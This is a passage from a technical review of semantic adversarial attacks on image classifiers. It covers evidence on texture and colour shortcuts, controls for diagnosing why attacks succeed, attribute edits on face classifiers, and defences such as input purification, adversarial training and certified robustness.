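More than one explanation can be true of the same image. A classifier might mislabel a yellow aubergine because yellow aubergines are rare, because they have the colour of a lemon, or for both reasons.

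Joshi and colleagues treat the output of their attribute editor as an approximation of the manifold and search for errors within it. They note that the DefenseGAN defence applies the same idea in reverse, using what a generator can produce to protect a classifier against pixel attacks. In the Fader Network results, optimised edits caused far more errors than random edits made with the same editor. This is some evidence that leaving the manifold is not the only cause of errors, because if it were, edits that stayed on the manifold would be harmless. The evidence is weak, since some edited faces had severe artefacts and the optimised edits may have been more extreme than the random ones.

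### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known evidence for a shortcut concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 classes, and kept only those that four networks classified correctly. They then combined pairs by style transfer, which matches Gram matrices.

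People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues measured shape bias as follows:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
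| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The table leaves out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which the networks recognised much less well than people did. Reliance on texture and unfamiliarity with such images explain this gap equally well, because the networks had been trained on photographs and not on drawings. Geirhos and colleagues designed the conflict images to avoid this problem.

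Their results also suggest that the bias towards texture comes from the training data. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, so training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn whole shapes. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every training photograph with that of a random painting, the same network's accuracy on the altered images was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the altered images had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture isn't built into the network's design.

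### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the conflict images. The borrowed texture brings colour and parts of outlines with it, so a classifier that gives the "texture" answer may be relying on those instead. The texture also usually covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the image than the shape does. Finally, the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

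Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that shape bias does not show how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that picks the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 labels, the networks named the shape for only 4% of the conflict images on average and the texture for 21%, and gave some other answer for the remaining three quarters. When they restricted the choice to the test's own classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias would be 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted list.

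People also agreed less about the textures in the conflict images than about the shapes. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

Burgert and colleagues removed features one at a time instead of setting them against each other. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 classes. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted the object's parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written class names rather than icons. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

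| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP with a ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

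The basic ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle. It should have lost little if it relied mainly on texture, because each tile keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts, and that modern training reduces this reliance.

The edits differ in strength, which makes the comparison between features less reliable. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. The shuffle may have reduced the network's accuracy more than the filter did partly because it removed more of the feature it targeted. Burgert and colleagues also picked mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Such photographs may contain several good cues, so losing one reduces accuracy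 less.

Comparing a network with people on the same edit avoids the problem that different edits may not be equally strong. When texture was smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 lost 20.5% of its accuracy and people lost only 2.1%. The network therefore either depended on texture much more than people did or coped worse with the artefacts of smoothing, even if shape mattered more to it than texture overall.

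Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that tests shape and texture in separate images instead of combining them in one. They measured how high the network ranked the correct label for each kind of image. The texture share of ResNet-50's score was 0.49 on this benchmark, compared with 0.77 on the older conflict images. But the shape images show objects that are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, while the texture images show different objects, such as strawberries. The 0.49 therefore depends partly on which classes Kim and colleagues chose, and it doesn't show which cue the network would rely on if an image contained both.

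For someone testing a semantic attack, the most important question is whether a misleading feature can override the others. Images with conflicting features test this, whereas removing a feature only shows whether the classifier needs it. A classifier might manage well without texture when the shape is clear and still change its answer when an attacker supplies a misleading texture. Burgert and colleagues' results therefore weaken the claim that networks identify objects mainly by texture, but they don't show that texture attacks must work in some other way.

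What a classifier relies on also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that among networks with the same ResNet-50 design, those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. Findings from ImageNet therefore may not apply to a classifier of skin lesions or farmland.

### Transformers and vision-language models

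Newer models seem to make more use of shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of images made from the same small patches in different arrangements, so a model has to use the arrangement to tell them apart. Vision transformers trained without labels or on images paired with text, including DINOv2 and SigLIP2, scored best. Transformers trained only on labelled images did worse, even when their accuracy was similar. Kim and colleagues also found a preference for shape in every version of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP they tested on their benchmark.

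*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether the internal features of recent transformers separate objects from their backgrounds. In several models, random textures made no difference to this separation. The paper doesn't conclude that these models never use texture, and separating an object from its background is a different task from naming it.

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models on the original conflict images by prompting them to choose a class from a list. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with about 60% for a version of CLIP that many of them use to process images. Changing only the wording of the prompt could move shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. Testers should therefore report the exact prompt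 and use the same one for the original and altered images. The models included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which newer models have since replaced. The objections to the conflict images also apply to this study.

A texture shortcut is therefore a less likely default explanation for a current model than it was for ResNet-50 in 2018. But none of these tests used a texture chosen by an optimiser, so they can't rule out a texture shortcut in a particular attack.

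### The green pretzel and the blue road

There is less evidence on colour. Bhattad and colleagues noticed that their colour attack often added colours that suit the target class. When they attacked a picture of a pretzel to make the classifier answer "golf cart", the whole picture took on a green tint. When they attacked a picture of a car to get "tench", a fish, the grey road turned blue. They suggest that the green resembled the grass in golf-cart photographs and the blue resembled water.

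These cases make a link between colour and class plausible, since the attack could have produced other colours. But Bhattad and colleagues don't measure the link, because they show examples without counting how often the added colour suits the target. To a viewer who knows that the target is a fish, blue looks like water, but a brown or green tint could have looked like a pond. The optimiser also changed many other things in the image, and any of them could have contributed to the misclassification.

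Both examples come from the less realistic version of the attack, which changes the colourisation network itself. The link was weaker in the main version, which adjusts only the colour hints. Bhattad and colleagues also give another explanation, that training images rarely contain patches that differ from their surroundings only in colour. Their paper therefore offers evidence for both a shortcut and rarity.

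A simpler experiment could measure the link between green and "golf cart". A tester would add the same green tint to 1,000 photographs of other things, without using an optimiser, then repeat this with magenta and other tints of equal strength. Suppose green caused errors on 12% of the photographs and magenta on 14%, but green produced "golf cart" 30 times and magenta only once. The similar error rates would suggest that unusual tints generally cause errors, while the 30 "golf cart" predictions would be evidence of a specific link with green.

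The basic ResNet-50 kept 92.4% of its accuracy on greyscale images, so it rarely needed colour to recognise an object. A strong misleading colour could still change its prediction, so the greyscale results don't settle whether it relied on colour when colour was present.

### Five controls

The tester should apply each control to both the original and the altered image, and exclude any pair where the control makes the classifier get the original wrong. Otherwise, errors caused by greyscale or blurring will look like effects of the attack.

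1. Convert the images to greyscale. If the error disappears, it depended on hue or saturation.
2. Make random edits of equal size. For a recolouring, this means moving the colours equally far in random directions, with the distance measured in a colour space such as CIELUV.
3. Remake the visible edit with another editor, matching its colour, position and strength as closely as possible.
4. Blur or compress the images lightly, at a setting where people can barely see the difference.
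5. Change one attribute in steps and hold the others fixed.

| Control | If the cause is a colour or texture shortcut | If the cause is rarity | If the cause is fine pixel patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Error goes for colour, usually stays for texture | Error goes if only the colours were unusual | Error may stay, because patterns in brightness survive |
| Random edits of equal size | Errors when the edit happens to suit another class, with a matching wrong label | Errors in many directions, with labels unrelated to the edit | Few errors |
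| Another editor | Same wrong label returns | Errors return if the result is equally unusual | Error usually goes |
| Light blur or compression | Error stays for colour, may weaken for texture | Error mostly stays | Error usually goes |
| One attribute at a time | Error follows one attribute | Errors increase towards extreme values or unusual combinations | No attribute reliably causes the error |

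No single row is enough to show what the classifier relied on. Converting to greyscale, for example, can't distinguish errors caused by a colour shortcut from errors caused by rare colours, so the tester also has to look at which wrong labels the random edits produce. Blurring is hard to interpret for texture attacks because texture is partly fine detail. If the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, any small disturbance may also remove the error.

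Results from Bhattad and colleagues illustrate the compression control. The main version of cAdv fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images, but on only 42.6% after JPEG compression at quality 75 and 40.8% after slight smoothing. A pixel attack's rate fell from 99.9% to 11.5% after compression and 14.5% after smoothing. These rates probably count only images that received the attacker's chosen label, so some of the others may have received a different wrong label. Compression at this quality leaves broad areas of colour almost unchanged, so the visible recolouring alone wasn't enough to keep the chosen label for more than half of the images, although it seems to have had more effect than the pixel attack's faint noise.

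By contrast, compression barely weakened Natural Color Fool, whose single colour rule can't draw fine patterns of its own.

### Testing the glasses attack

Joshi and colleagues' simplest attack shows how the controls work together. It adds glasses to a face to mislead a classifier that labels faces as male or female. One possible explanation for its success is that more men than women wore glasses in the training photographs, so the classifier learned to associate glasses with men. The tester can check for that imbalance by counting the men and women with glasses in those photographs.

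The attack adjusts only one number, so it has almost no room to tailor a pixel pattern to each face, though the editor might leave the same artefact on all of them. It also needs no optimiser, because the tester can try every value from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1 (61 edits per face) and plot the errors for women and men separately. With only two labels, a single wrong answer gives no clue to the cause, but comparing the error rates for women and men does. If glasses are a shortcut for "male", adding them should make the classifier mislabel women much more often than men. If rarity is the cause, errors should be concentrated outside the range from 0 to 1 used to train the editor, and they could affect both groups.

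Dark frames remain visible in greyscale and after light blurring, so an error caused by the glasses should usually survive both. The tester could also replace the Fader Network with AttGAN or, better, with photographs of the same people with and without real glasses. An error that appears only with the Fader Network's glasses probably comes from something else the network changed.

### When other attributes change too

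An edit meant to change one visible trait may also change another, and the classifier may be responding to the second. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, when they used a face generator to find out which traits cause errors in gender classification. Shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. An attacker who used that edit might conclude that short hair had fooled the classifier, when the classifier was responding to changes in the rest of the face, perhaps correctly.

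The unwanted change arises because the two attributes' directions in the generator's latent space overlap. Suppose the latent code has two numbers, the direction for shorter hair is (1, 0) and the direction for a more masculine face is (0.6, 0.8). Moving one unit along the hair direction then raises masculinity by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Balakrishnan and colleagues remove the overlap, a step called orthogonalisation:

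(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

This new direction leaves masculinity unchanged, because 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. It changes hair length by 0.64 per step, so changing it by a full unit requires a move of (1, −0.75).

Orthogonalisation removed the visible change in masculinity, but other attributes still changed together. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, and turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings, which the study did not measure. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore had five people rate every attribute of every face, and used those ratings instead of the settings they had given the generator. They also removed faces that people thought were probably fake, because even subtle artefacts can change a classifier's output.

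Their main test varied skin tone, hair length and gender together in 1,000 sets of eight faces. They ran two gender classifiers on these faces and on photographs of members of parliament. In the photographs, both classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. In the generated faces, they made more errors on women with shorter hair, while skin tone had no consistent effect. The photographs included almost no light-skinned women with short hair, so an effect of hair length could look like an effect of skin tone. But the earrings, which they did not measure, may have made dark-skinned women easier to classify and hidden a real effect of skin tone.

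The same mistake is easy to make with glasses. The table gives an invented example of the share of women's faces that a classifier gets wrong.

| | Looks young | Looks older |
|---|---|---|
| No glasses | 2% | 20% |
| Glasses | 4% | 22% |

Suppose all the original faces look young, and the edit that adds glasses also makes 90% of them look older. If the error rate is 4% for young-looking faces with glasses and 22% for older-looking faces with glasses, the edit raises the overall error rate from 2% to 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 22% = 20.2%. Glasses account for 2 percentage points of this increase and apparent age for 16.2, but a tester who looked only at the glasses setting would attribute all 18.2 points to glasses.

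With more attributes, the tester can estimate their separate effects by logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of an error, each x is people's rating of an attribute, and each β is that attribute's effect when the others stay the same. The estimate can be misleading if an important attribute is missing, as with the earrings, or if the formula leaves out the combined effects of attributes. It can also be misleading if the tester adjusts for something that the glasses cause. If real glasses make people look older, holding apparent age fixed would hide part of their effect.

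Balakrishnan and colleagues paid 1.2 cents per rating, so five ratings for each of eight attributes on 500 edited faces would cost $240.

Testing a face recogniser also requires knowing whether two generated faces still show the same person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) collected 555,000 human judgements of attributes and identity for 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces. In a test of an attribute attack, the same method could separate errors caused by the intended attribute change from cases where the edit turned the face into someone else's.

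## Making classifiers more robust and proving it

The easiest defence is to clean each image before classifying it, which requires no new training. Retraining the classifier on edited images takes more work but usually protects it better. The hardest option is to prove that no edit of a given kind can change the label.

### Cleaning the image first

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which removes much of a typical pixel attack. Bhattad and colleagues made adversarial images for ResNet-50 and passed them through several simple filters. They also tested the unfiltered images on two versions of a larger network, ResNet-152. The table shows how often the attacks still worked. Four-bit colour leaves 16 levels per channel, and smoothing replaces each pixel with a typical value from the 3 × 3 square around it.

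| Attack | JPEG | Four-bit colour | Smoothing | Ordinary ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 trained against pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative pixel attack | 12.7% | 28.6% | 21.6% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| cAdv, hints from one cluster | 52.3% | 47.8% | 50.5% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| cAdv, hints from eight clusters | 38.2% | 36.6% | 37.7% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| tAdv, standard version | 32.9% | 62.8% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 2.1% |
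| tAdv, most texture and three rounds | 35.2% | 61.4% | 39.7% | 22.3% | 6.9% |

For each of the four versions of tAdv, between 31% and 36% of the images survived compression. The colour variant that survived best was also the one people found least realistic.

In the last two columns, the trained ResNet-152 resists the colour attack only about as well as the ordinary one, because few of these images transfer to ResNet-152 at all. Training against pixel changes reduced the success of the texture attack by two thirds or more, which fits the earlier evidence that tAdv works largely through fine detail.

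These results probably overstate the protection, because the attacks weren't adapted to the filters.

DiffPure cleans an image by adding noise to drown out any adversarial pattern, then removing the noise with a diffusion model. A visible edit may survive, because the cleaned image only has to look plausible. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how well DiffPure and several simpler filters protect face verifiers from two dodging attacks. Their own attack, BoundStyle, changes the face's latent code in the generator StyleGAN3, which may age the face, turn it or change the lighting. DiffPrivate, an earlier attack, edits the face with a diffusion model.

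Against DiffPrivate, DiffPure raised the share of faces that still matched by up to 36.6 percentage points, and the simple filters raised it by up to 31.5. Against BoundStyle, the filters added at most 6.0 points, and DiffPure lowered the share by up to 6.0.

Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate adds faint pixel patterns along with its visible edits, which explains why cleaning helps so much. They found no clear sign of such patterns in BoundStyle's images. DiffPure's negative effect may come from small changes it makes to the face. Cleaning unaltered photographs of the same people would show how much those changes matter.

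### Training on combined edits

Adversarial training attacks each training image afresh, then adjusts the classifier to label the result correctly:

minimise E[ max_δ J(F(x_δ), y) ] over the classifier's parameters

Here x_δ is the training image x edited with settings δ, y is its correct label, and J is the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximum is the attack, and E is the average over training images.

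Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, apply this to six changes made one after another. Hue can take any value, saturation and contrast can change by up to 30%, brightness can change by up to 0.2, and the image can rotate by up to 10 degrees. The sixth is a norm-bounded pixel change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. In training, the attack takes seven gradient steps for each change.

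The order of the changes matters. Raising a pixel value of 0.5 by 0.2 and then multiplying it by 1.3 to increase contrast gives 0.91, while the opposite order gives 0.85. Hsiung and colleagues' attack therefore also searches for the most harmful order.

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers after three kinds of training. "Five edits" combines all the changes except the pixel change.

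| Images and training | Clean | Hue only | Five edits | Pixel change only | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 81.8% | 44.2% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel changes | 87.0% | 70.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, all six changes | 82.1% | 80.6% | 66.6% | 41.9% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 20.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, pixel changes | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 28.9% | 2.8% |
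| ImageNet, all six changes | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.8% |

Training against pixel changes alone halved accuracy under the five semantic edits, so a classifier advertised as robust may do worse than an ordinary one. Li and colleagues, whose attack changes the shape of handwritten digits, also found this training less effective against their images. Hsiung and colleagues ranked ten leading models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robustness to pixel changes, and found a correlation of less than 0.4 between the rankings under pixel attacks and under combined edits.

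Training on all six changes helped a lot when the attacker combined edits, but not when only hue changed. On ImageNet, the trained classifier was right on 51.0% of images under the hue attack and the ordinary one on 50.9%. The attack success rate fell from 34.3% to 17.7% because the trained classifier was 16 points less accurate on clean images, not because it was more accurate under attack. Under saturation, rotation, brightness or contrast changes alone, the ordinary classifier was more accurate on both collections. This training is worthwhile only if attackers are likely to combine changes or add pixel noise.

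The hue figures may also overstate the robustness of all the classifiers. The search changed the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's answer on 14.4% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Hosseini and Poovendran's first try, a single random hue shift, fooled their network on about the same share. The two networks differ, but an optimised search should do much better than one random try. A tester should also check the trained classifier on a grid of hues.

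Training on random semantic edits gives much of the benefit of training on optimised ones, without the search for the most damaging settings. Hsiung and colleagues applied random edits to the CIFAR-10 training images once, then continued training a classifier that already resisted pixel changes. Its accuracy under the five combined edits rose from 8.1% to 47.5%, compared with 67.8% for training on optimised edits. Making new random edits in every round might narrow the gap. On ImageNet, the full method with optimised edits took about three days on 64 graphics processors.

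### Choosing what to vary

For changes that have no simple formula, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training a classifier with a learned model of the change. A network learns to turn an image from one domain into another, for example by recolouring a house number, and a few adjustable settings control the result. The classifier then trains on these variants.

This helped less with hue on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than with brightness or contrast, because house numbers already come in many colours. Consistent with this, Hsiung and colleagues' hue attack lowered an ordinary SVHN classifier's accuracy only from 95.4% to 93.3%. It is worth checking how much a trait already varies in the data before using special training.

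Attribute-guided adversarial training, which Gokhale and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches over attribute values instead of pixel values. The classifier therefore trains on the combinations of attributes it handles worst.

If colour decides the label, training on every hue would teach the classifier to ignore the colour it needs. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies a similar problem in robots that must pick up objects of a particular colour while an attacker shines a spotlight on the scene. Its training method keeps hue fixed but varies saturation, contrast, sharpness and brightness widely. The robot succeeded in 88.8% of attacked trials, compared with 45.0% when brightness and saturation varied less during training. In trials without an attack, it never picked up an object of the wrong colour. The paper tests robot policies rather than classifiers, but the same approach might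 suit a traffic-light classifier.

### Attacks that the training did not include

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to make classifiers robust without listing attacks in advance. Their perceptual adversarial training trains against any change that keeps the image within a set LPIPS distance of the original. In their tests, LPIPS matched people's judgements of how visible a change was much better than pixel norms did.

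They tested classifiers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with five attacks: two kinds of norm-bounded change, a change to the image's JPEG coding, a slight warp, and the recolouring attack ReColorAdv. The last column shows the share of images still classified correctly under all five attacks.

| Training | Clean | Recolouring | Warping | ℓ∞ pixel change | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
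| Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| ℓ2 pixel changes | 75.3% | 31.2% | 22.8% | 46.1% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.1% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 32.5% |

Training on recolouring did not lower clean accuracy and worked well against recolouring, but it gave almost no protection against other attacks. Perceptual training lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points and gave some protection against all five attacks, none of which were used in the training.

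In 2019, Kang and colleagues proposed a benchmark for such unforeseen attacks, including optimised fog and snow. Their score compares a classifier's accuracy under an attack with that of classifiers trained against the same attack. On a simplified version of this score, perceptual training reached 65% of the accuracy that specialised training reached against recolouring (45.1% versus 69.3%), and training on ℓ2 changes reached 45% of it.

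The protection did not extend to larger changes. Hsiung and colleagues tested two of the perceptually trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on their five combined edits and measured accuracies of 17.5% and 12.2%, compared with 44.2% for an ordinary classifier. Perceptual training never includes a full hue shift, because its LPIPS distance from the original image is too large. Even within the perceptual limit, a slower and stronger attack by Laidlaw and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their most robust 100-class classifier to 2.4%. The five-attack benchmark is therefore a good measure of robustness to slight changes but a poor measure of robustness to unrestricted attacks.

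### Training face recognisers

Generative attacks are often too slow for adversarial training. DiffPrivate takes about 79 seconds per image and BoundStyle about eight. StyleAT, a defence by Shapira and colleagues, cuts BoundStyle from 30 steps to three and adds two steps of a pixel attack to the edited face. It also trains the recogniser on unaltered faces so that it doesn't lose accuracy on them.

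They tested the defended recogniser on pairs of photographs from two collections, LFW and VGG-Face, and gave the attacker full access to it. The table shows the share of genuine pairs that still matched at a false-match rate of 1%, measured on unaltered photographs.

| Photographs and attack | ResNet, undefended | ResNet, StyleAT | RepVGG, undefended | RepVGG, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, BoundStyle | 70.8% | 84.3% | 69.4% | 84.7% |
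| LFW, DiffPrivate | 71.8% | 86.6% | 72.7% | 92.6% |
| VGG-Face, BoundStyle | 59.6% | 65.4% | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| VGG-Face, DiffPrivate | 30.3% | 41.9% | 32.3% | 43.2% |

These figures are for medium-sized edits (a length of 2 for BoundStyle and 4 for DiffPrivate, in each generator's latent space). With the largest edits, people also became much worse at matching the faces, so some answers counted as failures may have been correct. The defence barely reduced accuracy on unaltered faces, in contrast to the results on ImageNet.

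DiffPrivate was not part of the training, so the improvement against it is some evidence that the defence generalises. But the attack wasn't entirely unforeseen, because Shapira and colleagues added the pixel step to counter patterns like DiffPrivate's. In a separate comparison, training on pixel changes improved robustness to DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points and barely affected robustness to BoundStyle. A new attack that uses neither StyleGAN nor pixel patterns would be a better test.

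Defences against adversarial accessories may not help against edits like BoundStyle's. Training on adversarial patches, which is meant to counter adversarial eyeglasses, made the recognisers less robust to BoundStyle in most settings, by up to six points. Shapira and colleagues tested only 372 pairs of photographs, so small differences between defences are uncertain.

### What a certificate states

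All these results come from attacks, and a stronger attack might do better. A certificate is a proof about one image and one range of edits:

F(T(x, a)) = F(x) for every a between −r and r

T is the edit (such as a brightness change), a is its strength, and r is the certified radius. Some certificates hold with certainty, while others have a small, stated probability of being wrong, such as 0.1%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof covers the required range.

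It is easier to check a classifier against every version of a named edit, such as a brightness change, than against every possible pixel change. A brightness change has only one parameter, whereas the keypoint game's guarantee required searching through an infeasible number of images.

### Writing the edit as a layer

Semantify-NN (Mohapatra et al., 2020) adds layers in front of the classifier. These layers take the strength of the edit as input and produce the edited image. Existing verification programs can then calculate which scores are possible over a whole range of strengths.

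For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, 0.6 and 0.2, and the classifier's lead for "car" over "frog" is 3 times the first value minus 5 times the second. The lead is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. A brightness offset b adds the same amount to both values, so the lead becomes:

3(0.6 + b) − 5(0.2 + b) = 0.8 − 2b

For offsets of up to 0.15 in either direction, the lead is at least 0.5, so the label can't change. A norm-bounded certificate of the same size would fail because it must also cover the case where the first value falls to 0.45 while the second rises to 0.35, which gives a lead of −0.4. The extra layer excludes this case because it makes the two pixels change together.

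Real classifiers are not linear, so the program calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible score but may be wider than necessary. Splitting the edit's range into short intervals and checking each one separately gives tighter bounds on the score. The calculation becomes slower and less precise as networks get larger, which has mostly limited this approach to small classifiers.

### Adding noise to the edit's parameter

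TSS (Transformation-Specific Smoothing), a method from 2021, works with large classifiers because it only needs to run them. For a brightness change, it makes many copies of the image, adds a random offset to each, and returns the most common label. The offsets follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the top class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the certified radius is:

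r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a share p of the values lie. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so:

r = 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.128

The proof works because brightness offsets add up. If an attacker brightens the image by a, the random offsets are simply centred on a instead of 0. The two bell curves overlap, which limits how far the top class's probability can fall:

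| Attacker's offset | Lowest possible probability of the top class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 0.05 | 78.3% |
| 0.10 | 61.1% |
| 0.128 | 50.0% |
| 0.15 | 41.4% |

No other class can overtake the top one for changes of up to 0.128, which is about 33 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The tester has to estimate the probabilities from samples. If 930 of 1,000 copies are labelled "car", for example, the true probability is at least 90% with 99.9% confidence. The certificate applies only to this majority vote, so the deployed system has to run the classifier many times for every image.

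The calculation also leaves out clipping, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker darkens a pixel by subtracting 0.128 from its value of 0.1. The proof uses a value of −0.028, but the saved image contains 0. If the random offset is then +0.05, the classifier receives 0.05 instead of 0.022. A strict certificate has to exclude changes that clip any pixel, or account for clipping separately.

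Rotation causes a similar problem, because rotating an image twice by five degrees blurs it more than rotating it once by ten. TSS therefore samples many angles and bounds how much the image can change between them.

### Certificates over latent codes

For edits such as ageing a face, the range can be a set of latent codes. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues certified classifiers along straight lines between two codes, for example from a face to the same face with one attribute changed. Such a proof covers only images the generator can produce, and it doesn't establish that the correct label stays the same along the line.

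Certifying a recogniser by adding noise to the whole latent code, as TSS does with a brightness offset, would be difficult. To certify every edit up to a length of 2 when the top answer has a probability of 90%, σ would have to be about 1.56 (2/1.28). If the code had 512 numbers, the noise would typically have a length of about 35 (1.56 × √512). The recogniser would therefore need to identify faces after random changes nearly 18 times as long as the certified edits. Shapira and colleagues avoided edits longer than 3 because such edits could change who the face appears to show. Adding noise only along one attribute's direction is much more practical, but it certifies only edits to that attribute.

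Shapira and colleagues suggest noise in the latent space as future work. StyleAT itself comes with no certificate.

### How a true certificate can mislead

A certificate covers only the type of change it was proved for. For example, a classifier that receives only the saturation and value of each pixel is provably robust to any whole-image hue shift, because hue shifts change neither number (apart from rounding). But ReColorAdv could still fool this classifier, because it can also change brightness and saturation.

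In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein also showed that an attack can produce images that get the wrong label and a certificate for that label with a large radius. Their attack makes large but smooth changes that resemble shadows or a change in lighting. It penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and between colour channels, and searches for images that the classifier still gets wrong after random noise is added.

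These certificates were mathematically correct. In the brightness example, the original car might be certified as "car" for offsets of up to 0.128. If an attacker brightens it by 0.6, the new image might be certified as "frog" for further offsets of up to 0.128 in either direction. The second certificate proves only that the classifier also labels images near the altered one "frog". A deployed system receives only the altered image, so a large radius isn't evidence that the label is right.
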